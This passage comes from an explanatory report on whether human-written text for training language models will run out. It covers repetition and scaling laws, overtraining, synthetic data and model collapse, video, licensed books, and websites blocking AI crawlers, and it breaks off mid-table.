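P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant of about 0.023 at the usual weight decay. With 20 distinct tokens per parameter, four epochs add only 0.0035 to the loss. With one distinct token per parameter they add 0.07. Raising weight decay to 1.0 cuts P to 0.007, or by about 70%. A more detailed version of the formula fits better, and in it each extra pass does more harm than the last.

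The new formula also changes the advice on how to spend extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting more of it into extra epochs than into a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues traced this to constants borrowed from the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, which fitted Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs poorly. When they refitted the constants to those runs, the advice reversed. They also tested it directly with 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7, while one with 950 million trained for seven reached 19.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

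Strong weight decay makes a model slightly worse when it sees its text only once, so developers with plenty of text had little reason to use it. Villalobos and colleagues had expected easy gains like this in 2022, though not every new technique adds much. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined strong weight decay with training on copies of the text that had random words hidden, and estimated that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

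### Whether the four-epoch rule holds for large models

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) conclude in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that large models gain less from repetition than small ones. If so, repetition matters less for the forecasts. They kept the form of Muennighoff's formula but let R\* depend on the size of the model and the number of distinct tokens per parameter. In their fit, R\* falls as either one rises. They conclude that four epochs is the right number only for models with about 3 billion parameters, trained near the compute-optimal ratio. For larger models, or with more distinct tokens per parameter, the right number is lower.

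With Qin and colleagues' constants, R\* is about 2 for such a model, so repeating the text endlessly would help only as much as adding new text about twice the size of the original, instead of fifteen times. For a model like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, R\* is about 0.2, and repetition would barely help. But they trained no model larger than 600 million parameters, so the Llama 3 figure is an extrapolation to a model more than 100 times larger.

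The 8.7-billion-parameter run from 2023 provides a rough check on the new formula. Under that formula, the run's three repetitions should have been worth about 1.7 passes over fresh text. That would have raised the loss by 1% to 2%, depending on the published constants used, but the measured increase was 0.5%. The two groups used different text and settings, but the comparison suggests that the formula overestimates the harm from repetition in large models.

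*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) showed why experiments on model size seem to conflict. The harm from repetition depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. When models of different sizes all trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When larger models trained on proportionally more text, the best number stayed close to 4 on web pages. A larger model therefore needs fewer epochs on a fixed training set, but not necessarily on one that grows with the model.

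Chai and Xiong contradict Qin and colleagues outright by finding that repetition becomes more valuable as the training budget per parameter rises. In their runs, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after about five epochs with 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs with 300. They argue that Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repetition from a fitted curve, and that where such a curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in the amount of text. Their objection seems good, because they read the values off measured runs instead. But their models were also small and were trained without weight decay.

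The kind of text and the way a developer repeats it also matter. Chai and Xiong found that code tolerates less repetition than prose. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code had clearly passed its best performance, while one trained on books had not. Repeating each portion of the text many times in a row was far worse than returning to it once per epoch. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that 16 passes over a collection of mathematical text beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters, but 8 passes were better for one with 520 million and took half the training.

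Real training sets are mixtures, so a developer can repeat the scarce parts without repeating everything. Sedova and colleagues combined small amounts of German, mathematics and other specialized text with plentiful fresh web text, and found that models could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times because the fresh text kept them from overfitting. This can help a developer short of mathematics papers or Swahili text, but it doesn't enlarge the total stock of text by the same factor, because it works only while most of the training set is fresh.

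None of these experiments comes close to frontier scale. The largest model in the 2023 comparison had about an eighth as many parameters as the larger Llama 3 model, and it trained on 44 billion distinct tokens, about 1/340 of Llama 3's 15 trillion. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used 1/75,000 as much text as Llama 3. Repetition could plausibly yield a factor of two to five for frontier models with enough text per parameter, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

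### Why developers use more text than they need

Overtraining instead uses up the stock of text faster. Developers do it because they pay to train a model once but pay to run it every time someone uses it. Stern and colleagues note that developers therefore rarely train deployed models at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. According to Kim and colleagues, developers now use as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter.

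Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, close to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio. By the corrected scaling law, a compute-optimal model with about 32 billion parameters, trained on about 640 billion tokens, would have had the same loss. Training the smaller model took nearly six times as much compute and 23 times as much text.

The smaller model takes a quarter as much compute to run. Processing a token takes about 2N operations, so the smaller model saves about 48 billion operations per token and makes up for its extra training compute after about 12 trillion tokens of use. A developer who expects more use than that saves money by overtraining, as long as text is cheap. The calculation leaves out the cost of text, and the result would change if a developer could not find 15 trillion good tokens.

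A shortage of text would therefore push developers back towards larger models trained on fewer tokens. They could then train a small model to imitate the large one, as Kim and colleagues did, and keep some of the savings. So developers can cut back on overtraining and still build better models.

### How much time this bought

If the largest training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, as Villalobos and colleagues estimated, repeating, filtering and overtraining each shift the projected date when text runs out by a predictable amount.

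| Change | Equivalent change in supply or demand | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Using filtered web text | 5 times the supply | 1.8 years later |
| Four epochs, by the 2023 formula | 3.7 times the supply | 1.5 years later |
| Forty epochs, by the 2023 formula | 15 times the supply | 3.1 years later |
| Strong weight decay and combined models, at their estimated limit | 5.2 times the supply | 1.9 years later |
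| Training on partly hidden text | 1.3 times the supply | 4 months later |
| Overtraining tenfold, like the larger Llama 3 | 3.2 times the demand | 1.3 years earlier |
| Overtraining like the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 | 9.7 times the demand | 2.6 years earlier |

The 2024 forecast already includes filtering and modest repetition, which together added between two and a half and four years. Strong weight decay and combined models might add almost two more years, if a result from 200 million tokens holds at many trillions. The two rows for repetition are alternatives, and the second is inefficient because 40 epochs take 2.6 times as much compute as training on the fresh text they replace.

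Each of these gains, such as moving from one epoch to four, can be made only once, while demand keeps multiplying. More compute does not help indefinitely either. In Chai and Xiong's fitted curves for half a billion distinct tokens, the loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and within the range they tested, a larger model or more passes raised it. Strong weight decay delays that rise, but Kim and colleagues expected a single model trained on their 200 million tokens to reach a loss no lower than 3.43, even with unlimited compute.

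## Synthetic data as a replacement for human text

Filtering and repetition stretch the existing stock of human text, while synthetic data, which AI models write or rewrite, could add to it. Researchers have made opposite predictions about what would happen if developers relied on synthetic data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models would decay as the web filled with text from earlier models. They expected text from before the spread of chatbots to become more valuable, which would favor the companies that had collected it first. The optimistic prediction is that better models will write better training text, which will produce still better models, and that the supply will become almost unlimited. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company Nvidia, described such a "flywheel"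 as its guiding principle but claimed only that the data would keep improving.

Synthetic text can be generated in sufficient volume, but there is disagreement about how much a model can learn from it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated about 33 million tokens per hour on each AI chip. At that speed, 10,000 chips could generate 300 trillion tokens, as much as the estimated effective stock of human text, in about 38 days.

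### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. The continuations formed a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset instead of the original articles, used it to write another dataset, and so on.

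Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. The model had scored 115 before any Wikipedia training, so the later generations had kept much of what the first one learned. But their writing was clearly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Part of the damage comes from sampling. Suppose a fact appears on average in one of every million sentences a model writes, and the model writes a million sentences. The chance that the fact appears in none of them is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If it is missing, the next model cannot learn it from that dataset, and later models cannot recover it. Rare material therefore disappears first, and the text becomes more uniform with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues proved that for a simple bell-curve model with a fixed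 sample size, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. Language models also make errors, which the next generation learns as if they were facts.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, and the models got only slightly worse.

### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers do not throw away old text when they collect new text. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size for the next generation. The loss rose for every model size when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

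The second series also had more training data, which could have explained the result. The researchers therefore ran a third series, in which they grew the synthetic dataset just as fast but removed the original stories. Those models still got worse, but more slowly.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, which shows why keeping the old data helps. Each generation fits a line to noisy data, then produces data for the next. If the new data replace the old, every generation adds the same squared error, so after n generations the total is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the training set at generation i. Its noise moves the line only 1/i as far as it would if the batch were the whole training set, which adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first model's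 error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times. The table shows the approximate error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | Replaced, dataset stays the same size | Replaced, dataset grows | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 1.64 |

The outcome depends on whether the original text stays in the training set, as it does for a company with an archive of the older web. But the proof shows only that the damage is bounded, not that synthetic text helps. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. The experiment also used no human text, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

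New text from the web is a harder case. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse. To do this with web text, a developer has to tell human pages from machine-written ones, and Shumailov and colleagues saw no clear way to do so at scale.

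### Three ways to generate training text

The models in the collapse experiments imitated their training data, and nobody selected or corrected their output. Developers who generate text for real training sets control the process much more closely.

One method is to have a large model write textbooks and exercises from a list of topics. Microsoft's Phi models made this method well known. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports that Phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of such text and web pages, beat models up to ten times larger. The facts come from the large model, so it needs broad knowledge, and its mistakes and gaps pass into the new model. The topic list can also favor subjects that the benchmarks test. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found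 that training on textbook-style text alone gave notably worse results than training on unfiltered web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web text alone, but only after about 20 billion tokens of training.

Rephrasing takes the facts from a web page instead. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite pages in four styles: text a toddler could understand, Wikipedia-style prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They mixed the rewritten text with the original pages in equal parts, partly so that the new model would still learn to cope with typos and untidy writing. Training on the mix took about a third of the compute to reach the same performance as training on the original pages alone.

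The third method uses problems whose answers a machine can check. A developer has a model make many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests. Software checks each attempt, and only the successful ones go into the training data. In reinforcement learning, the same check supplies the score. Lean can check mathematical proofs. Checking adds information the model did not have about which attempts were right, so the model can learn to do reliably what it used to manage once in a hundred tries, without absorbing its own errors. However, it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, and no program can check a history essay in the same way.

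### From a web page to a training set

Nemotron-CC shows how rephrasing works at scale. Su and colleagues began with 99 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024. Software extracted the readable text from each page, kept only the English pages and removed duplicates. Three classifiers, small models trained to judge text, then scored each page from 0 to 19, and the page kept the highest of the three scores. The team combined classifiers because their ratings often differ. Only 10% of the pages rated highly by at least one of two widely used classifiers were rated highly by both. To test how useful the pages were for training, the researchers grouped them by score, continued training a partly trained model on each group, and used the results to sort the groups into five quality levels.

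A 12-billion-parameter model called Mistral NeMo rewrites poor pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. From each of the best pages, the same model produces a condensed version, a passage of extracted facts, a list of key points and a set of questions with answers. One published example is whether flossing is important for people who brush twice a day. The team left pages of middling quality as they were because it lacked the time and computing power to rewrite them. It split long pages into pieces because the model tended to drop details from longer passages. A final program deletes unfinished answers, stock openings and anything under 50 tokens.

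The model wrote about 1.5 trillion tokens from 451 billion tokens of the best pages, and 336 billion tokens from 403 billion tokens of the worst. The finished dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text, which is about 30% of the total.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from this dataset. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size and training length, but its average over ten benchmarks was only half a point higher. In a smaller test that isolated the effect of rephrasing, replacing four of eight passes through the best pages with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8% to 56.7%. Rewriting the poor pages raised the average by 1.5 points but lowered the MMLU score by 1.1, possibly because the rewriting introduced false statements. The team did not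 check the rewritten text for accuracy.

### Faster learning

Many experiments with synthetic data measure how quickly a model learns, not how much human text it needs. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Some of the speed-up may have come from cleaning up pages that a developer would normally filter out.

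DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reported a similar gain in August 2025 for its own method, BeyondWeb. The method rewrites good web pages in many formats and styles, and the company trained on a mixture of 40% rewritten text and 60% ordinary web text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of this mixture averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks. The same model scored 56.6% with web text alone and 61.1% when the synthetic part came from Nemotron-CC. With BeyondWeb, it matched the web-only score after 23 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold reduction. But BeyondWeb started from better pages than those in the web-only training set, so part of the reduction may come from the selection of pages.

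In April 2026, Niklaus and colleagues released FinePhrase, a synthetic dataset of 486 billion tokens. They had first generated over a trillion tokens to compare instructions, generators and source pages. Turning pages into tables, tutorials, mathematics problems or lists of frequently asked questions worked better than most kinds of paraphrase. A 1.7-billion-parameter generator wrote the whole dataset in about 14,700 chip-hours. The researchers tested the dataset by mixing it with filtered web text and training 1.2-billion-parameter models on the mix. The best version averaged 17.2 on 12 benchmarks, against 13.8 for DCLM, a strong collection of filtered web pages. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and factual knowledge. DCLM was slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense.

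Variety in the synthetic text mattered more than whether each output was complete and followed instructions. One generator followed the instructions for mathematics problems perfectly, but 115 of its 1,000 sampled outputs began with identical text. Another finished only 68% of its solutions, but its output was more varied, and models trained on it performed better.

### Doing more with scarce text

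Two experiments from 2026 bear more directly on the forecasts, because the researchers deliberately limited the human text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, reused the conditions of their 2025 study, with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They had Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, write up to 32 new versions of each document. They then measured the loss on ordinary web text, which is a strict test because practice with question formats does little to lower it. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, an improvement equivalent to starting with 1.48 times as much human text.

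Joining all versions of a document into one long "megadoc" increased this to 1.64 times. Splitting the original into parts and inserting machine-written reasoning between them increased it to 1.80. Even so, synthetic tokens were much less useful than human ones. The 32 simple rephrasings came to about 3.7 billion tokens but helped only as much as 96 million additional human tokens, a ratio of about 39 to 1.

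In May 2026, Yu and Xiong reported larger gains with a system called SynPro in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They gave most of their models a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of human text. A 1-billion-parameter generator rephrased each document and turned it into questions, comparisons and other exercises. They trained the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source and covering what the model being pretrained had not yet learned. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the generator and had it write another batch.

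With SynPro and 4 billion tokens of human text, a 2-billion-parameter model did as well on nine benchmarks as it would have with 74 billion fresh tokens. Simply repeating the human text matched only 22 billion fresh tokens, so SynPro's advantage over repetition was 3.4-fold. For a 400-million-parameter model, it was 5.2-fold. These figures probably overstate the saving in human text, because Yu and Xiong steered the generator with a separate collection of written tasks, and some of the gain may come from practice at answering test questions. On HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a short description, the larger SynPro model scored 53.9%, against 56.5% for a model trained on fresh human text.

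### What developers disclose, and Stanford's verdict

Synthetic data is now a normal part of training. DatologyAI listed Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models whose developers had reported substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it. Niklaus and colleagues identified several recent models pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. In a training set of 30 trillion tokens, 500 billion would be less than 2%. Outsiders cannot tell what the share is in the leading closed models, and it could be far higher.

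Stanford HAI found "no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully offset real-data depletion" in pretraining. It said that mixing synthetic and real data can speed up learning five- to tenfold but does not produce better final performance than real data alone. Its example of training only on synthetic text was the SynthLLM models from *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), which get strong results in mathematics but trail the leading models. It was more positive about post-training, where studies from 2025 found synthetic data useful for reinforcement learning and reasoning.

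The Index's remark about final performance conflicts with the study behind the speed-up figure. In that study, Kang and colleagues projected that most mixtures would eventually reach a lower loss than web text alone. This is weak evidence that synthetic text beats good human text, because they extrapolated from small models and compared against unfiltered pages.

The main verdict still holds after the 2026 experiments. Niklaus and colleagues got better results from mixtures of human and synthetic text than from synthetic text alone in all four of their formats. For tutorials, the mixture scored 14.3 and synthetic text alone scored 12.3. The best proportion is less certain. Kang and colleagues found about 30% synthetic text best for rephrased pages, while Niklaus and colleagues saw a peak between 60% and 80%. The first group measured loss on human text and the second measured benchmark scores,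 which could explain much of the difference.

### How far the limit moved

When synthetic data is made by rephrasing existing text, the model that writes it does not have to be larger than the model it helps to train. If synthetic data worked only when a stronger model wrote it, it could help small developers catch up but could not help the leaders.

| Experiment | Generator | Largest model trained on its text |
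|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Su and colleagues | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 8 billion |
| Kim and colleagues, megadocs | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Gemma 3, 1 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Yu and Xiong, SynPro | OLMo 2, 1 billion | 2 billion |

Beyond a modest size, using a larger model to generate synthetic text helps little. Kang and colleagues got better text from a model with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but no further gain from one with 70 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion parameters were usually enough.

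Apart from their size, it also matters that these generators had already learned from large amounts of human text. Llama 3.1 had trained on far more text than Kim and colleagues allowed their own models, and some of its knowledge may have entered the rewritten documents. They doubt that this explains all of their gains, but they could not test it because training a generator from scratch would have cost too much. SynPro offers some support for their view. When Yu and Xiong stopped rewarding faithfulness to the source, the generator was free to add outside knowledge, yet the advantage over repetition fell from 5.2-fold to 2.1-fold. None of these experiments reproduces the situation of a leading company, which would have to use a generator that had learned from much the same stock of text as the new model.

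If the gains do carry over to frontier models, they would delay the date when human text runs out. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, the delay would be about five months for the 1.48-fold gain from simple rephrasing, about eight months for the 1.80-fold gain from megadocs, and 1.4 to 1.9 years for SynPro's 3.4- to 5.2-fold gain over repetition. The longest delay would move the median forecast from 2028 to 2030 at the latest. For general prose, the shorter delays are more believable because they come from the stricter test.

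In mathematics and code, a developer with a reliable checker can keep producing new problems and correct solutions as long as compute is available. Rephrasing, by contrast, can present a fact in 32 ways, but only if someone has already written that fact down.

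## Video, licensed archives and private data as further supply

Most of what people know, say and do never reaches a public web page, but some of it is recorded in video, private messages, printed books and files on office computers. In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that the world had too few images and videos to prevent a shortage of training data. Two months later their institute, Epoch AI, estimated that images and video might contribute as much training data as text. The weakest part of both estimates is how they convert images and video into text tokens.

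### Counting pictures and messages as tokens

An image has no natural length in tokens, so Villalobos and colleagues averaged two extremes. Earlier research had put the information in an image at three text tokens or more, while the software that feeds images into models often uses hundreds. The geometric mean is about 30 tokens per image. People take roughly two trillion photographs a year, so ten years of them come to a few hundred trillion tokens, and the published figure is 300 trillion. This counts every photograph taken, including those that stay on people's phones.

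The team based its video estimate on YouTube, which receives more than 500 hours of footage a minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. They assumed ten years of uploads at that rate. Because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic, they also assumed it holds 7% of all online video. They counted each second as a separate image of 30 tokens. Those inputs give about 4,050 trillion tokens, but the published figure is 1,350 trillion, which matches 10 tokens a second. The difference shifts the forecast date by about 15 months.

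Epoch AI's later estimate was much lower. It assumed about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the whole internet, at 22 tokens each, for a total of roughly 400 trillion tokens. Ten trillion seconds is about what YouTube alone receives in ten years. The figure of 22 tokens comes from an unusually compact image encoding. Chameleon, an image-and-text model from Meta, uses 1,024 tokens per image, which would give almost 50 times as many tokens for the same pictures. Because the count depends so heavily on the encoding, the totals are a poor guide to how much a language model could learn from the material.

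Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text closed platforms and private messages hold. Facebook's three billion users each write roughly one post and five comments a month, and the researchers estimated a stock of 100 trillion tokens from this. They divided that by Facebook's share of web traffic to get 3,000 trillion for all closed platforms. The same method gave only 140 trillion when they started from Reddit, and they settled on an average of 760 trillion. For messaging, they used a report that Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020. At a few words each, that came to about 165 trillion tokens a year and more than a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) in all.

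### Why tripling the stock gains so little time

Villalobos and colleagues added these two private stores, at about a quadrillion tokens each, to a high estimate of web text of similar size. The total of 3 quadrillion is three times the web text alone. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, demand catches up with a tripled supply in

log(3)/log(2.4) ≈ 1.25 years.

Their own figure was about a year and a half, presumably because demand grows more slowly later in half of their projection. Adding the same 2 quadrillion tokens to their central estimate of 510 trillion tokens of web text would increase the supply almost fivefold, but would still provide only 1.8 more years.

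They also doubted that anyone would train on most of it. Using private messages would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected it, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are likely to be worse training material than web pages, and competing companies hold them, so no single developer could combine them all. WhatsApp also encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, which prevents even WhatsApp's owner from using a large part of the estimated quadrillion.

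### Transcribing video

OpenAI ran short of good text before the 2022 forecasts appeared. According to a New York Times investigation, reprinted in Business Standard's *How tech giants cut corners to harvest data for AI* (2024), the company had used up every source of reputable English text on the internet by late 2021. Its researchers built Whisper, a speech recognition program that could turn YouTube videos into new conversational text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4* puts the amount of video transcribed at more than a million hours. Days before the report, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had said such transcription would be a "clear violation" of the site's rules.

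The amount of text was small. People speak at no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second, so a million hours of speech contains at most 18 billion tokens. That is about 0.14% of GPT-4's training set, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated at around 13 trillion tokens. Ten years of YouTube uploads would come to less than 50 trillion tokens, even if someone were talking in every second of them. The text was presumably attractive because it was natural conversation, which is much scarcer on the web than written prose.

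### Whether video improves language ability

Video can replace missing text only if training on it improves a model's language ability. *VidLanKD* (2021) describes an early finding that training on text paired with images or video did not improve language understanding and sometimes harmed it, because captions use a smaller and less varied vocabulary than ordinary text.

Several groups ran better-controlled experiments in 2026. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video. The model trained with video predicted web text slightly better but did slightly worse on an unfamiliar collection of notes. By the corrected scaling law, doubling the text instead of adding video would have lowered the loss by only about 0.02. An effect that small is hard to detect,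 so the experiment is stronger evidence that video does little harm than that it doesn't help.

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the images. They trained pairs of models on the same plain text and illustrated documents, but replaced every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. Across six model sizes, the loss on plain text differed by 0.006% on average, with the models trained on blanks having the lower loss. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also close. The images did help models predict the accompanying text, and this advantage grew from about 3% to 8% as compute increased. They also helped the largest model with some spatial problems posed in words, such as navigation.

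Adding text to a model's training data seems to improve its visual skills much more than adding visual data improves its language skills. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text, and language scores fell slightly. When they added text to a fixed amount of visual data, every visual skill improved. They attribute the drop in language scores largely to the captions, which differ from ordinary prose.

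The most direct test of video as extra supply came from Meta in October. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite the estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens as a reason to try it. They further trained a finished language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict each next piece of the picture in 7 million YouTube clips without captions. They then trained this model and a copy without the video training to answer questions about images. The video-trained model scored 2.9 points higher than the copy on video benchmarks and 5.1 points higher on image benchmarks.

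The version trained on video averaged 48.9 on text, against 48.0 for the version trained without it. The original model scored 51.4 before any visual training. Training to answer questions about images lowered both versions' text scores, especially in mathematics, and the video seems at most to have limited the loss. Even that is uncertain, because two tuning runs from the same starting model differed on one reasoning test by more than twice the gap between the two versions. The gains in vision also levelled off after 30% of the video.

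All of these models are small, and a larger one might learn more from video. So far, though, it is a mistake to add video's token count to the stock of text. Images and video have become large sources of data for models that process visual input. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that images made up 10% to 40% of the training data of multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text. But images and video have replaced almost none of the text used to train general language ability.

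### Books, licences and paid work

Books are the obvious source of good prose that isn't on the web. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and a group of authors sued. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

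The ruling closed off piracy but still allowed developers to buy used books for a few dollars each and scan them. Other courts could disagree. Libraries have released older books without dispute. In 2025, Harvard published the scanned text of nearly a million volumes, mostly in the public domain, containing about 242 billion tokens.

Publishers and forums have sold AI developers access to their text. Epoch AI lists Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media among those with OpenAI agreements. According to 2024 press reports, News Corp's deal with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years, and Reddit's deal with Google about $60 million a year. These prices are high for the amount of text, but buyers also get a steady supply of new material and sometimes the right to show it to users. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total volume of training data,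 but thought it might notably affect the best sources, such as books and reputable news.

The most expensive option is to pay people to produce new data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about 88 trillion tokens, enough to delay the date when data runs out by three or four months if models train on it once.

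Developers therefore pay for expertise rather than volume, hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems, reference answers and marking schemes. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt one such problem thousands of times, so the problem's value depends little on its length. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs, such as documents and spreadsheets, to measure its agents against.

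A small set of recordings of people using computers can also make a much larger set of videos useful for training. OpenAI did this in 2022 with the video game Minecraft. Online videos of the game show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements, then trained a model to infer those actions from the video. It used that model to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second model to play the game from the labelled video. The same approach could in principle turn recordings of office work into training data for AI agents, though employers and customers may object to sharing what is on the screen.

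The table compares the sizes of these sources. The figure for books uses an average of about 140,000 tokens per book, which Villalobos and colleagues measured in a sample. The figure for experts assumes that they type without a break for 250 working days.

| Source | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Speech in a million hours of YouTube | at most 18 billion |
| A year of typing by 10,000 experts | at most 60 billion |
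| Harvard's released books | 242 billion |
| All posts and comments on Reddit | 600 billion |
| Seven million pirated books | 1 trillion |

Together these sources amount to less than 1% of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, but developers value them for their quality.

### Customers' conversations

Chatbot conversations could be a much larger source. ChatGPT's users send around 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. At a guessed average of 50 tokens per prompt, that comes to about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any disclosed training set for an open-weight model. Many prompts would be near-duplicates or too short to teach a model much, but conversations also show whether an answer satisfied the user.

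OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy in 2025. Both exclude business customers by default. Consumer conversations are the largest private source of data that developers can lawfully use, but they are also one of the hardest for outsiders to assess because neither company publishes how much of this material it uses.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for using private data, argues that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data and that more than 180 zettabytes remain. If all those bytes were text, they would hold about 90 million times as many tokens as the indexed web, so nearly all of them must be something else. The total therefore doesn't measure the supply of text, though hospital records and laboratory results could still be very useful for particular tasks.

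### Websites that close to AI crawlers

While developers looked for new sources of data, many websites began to restrict crawling of their pages. A site can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied.

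The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, measured the early stage of this withdrawal in *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), which examined the sites behind three popular collections of training text. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens from sites that fully barred an AI-related crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%. The study counted a site as closed if it barred any one of seven organizations, so most developers lost access to less text than these figures suggest. Terms of service restricted far more text, including 45% of C4, but most crawlers do not follow them.

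Later surveys count sites instead of tokens. The most recent is AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), and the highest figure comes from *AI preferences and opt-out signals* by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler and CCBot is Common Crawl's.

| Survey | Sites | Share blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Top million | GPTBot 10.6%, CCBot 9.5% |
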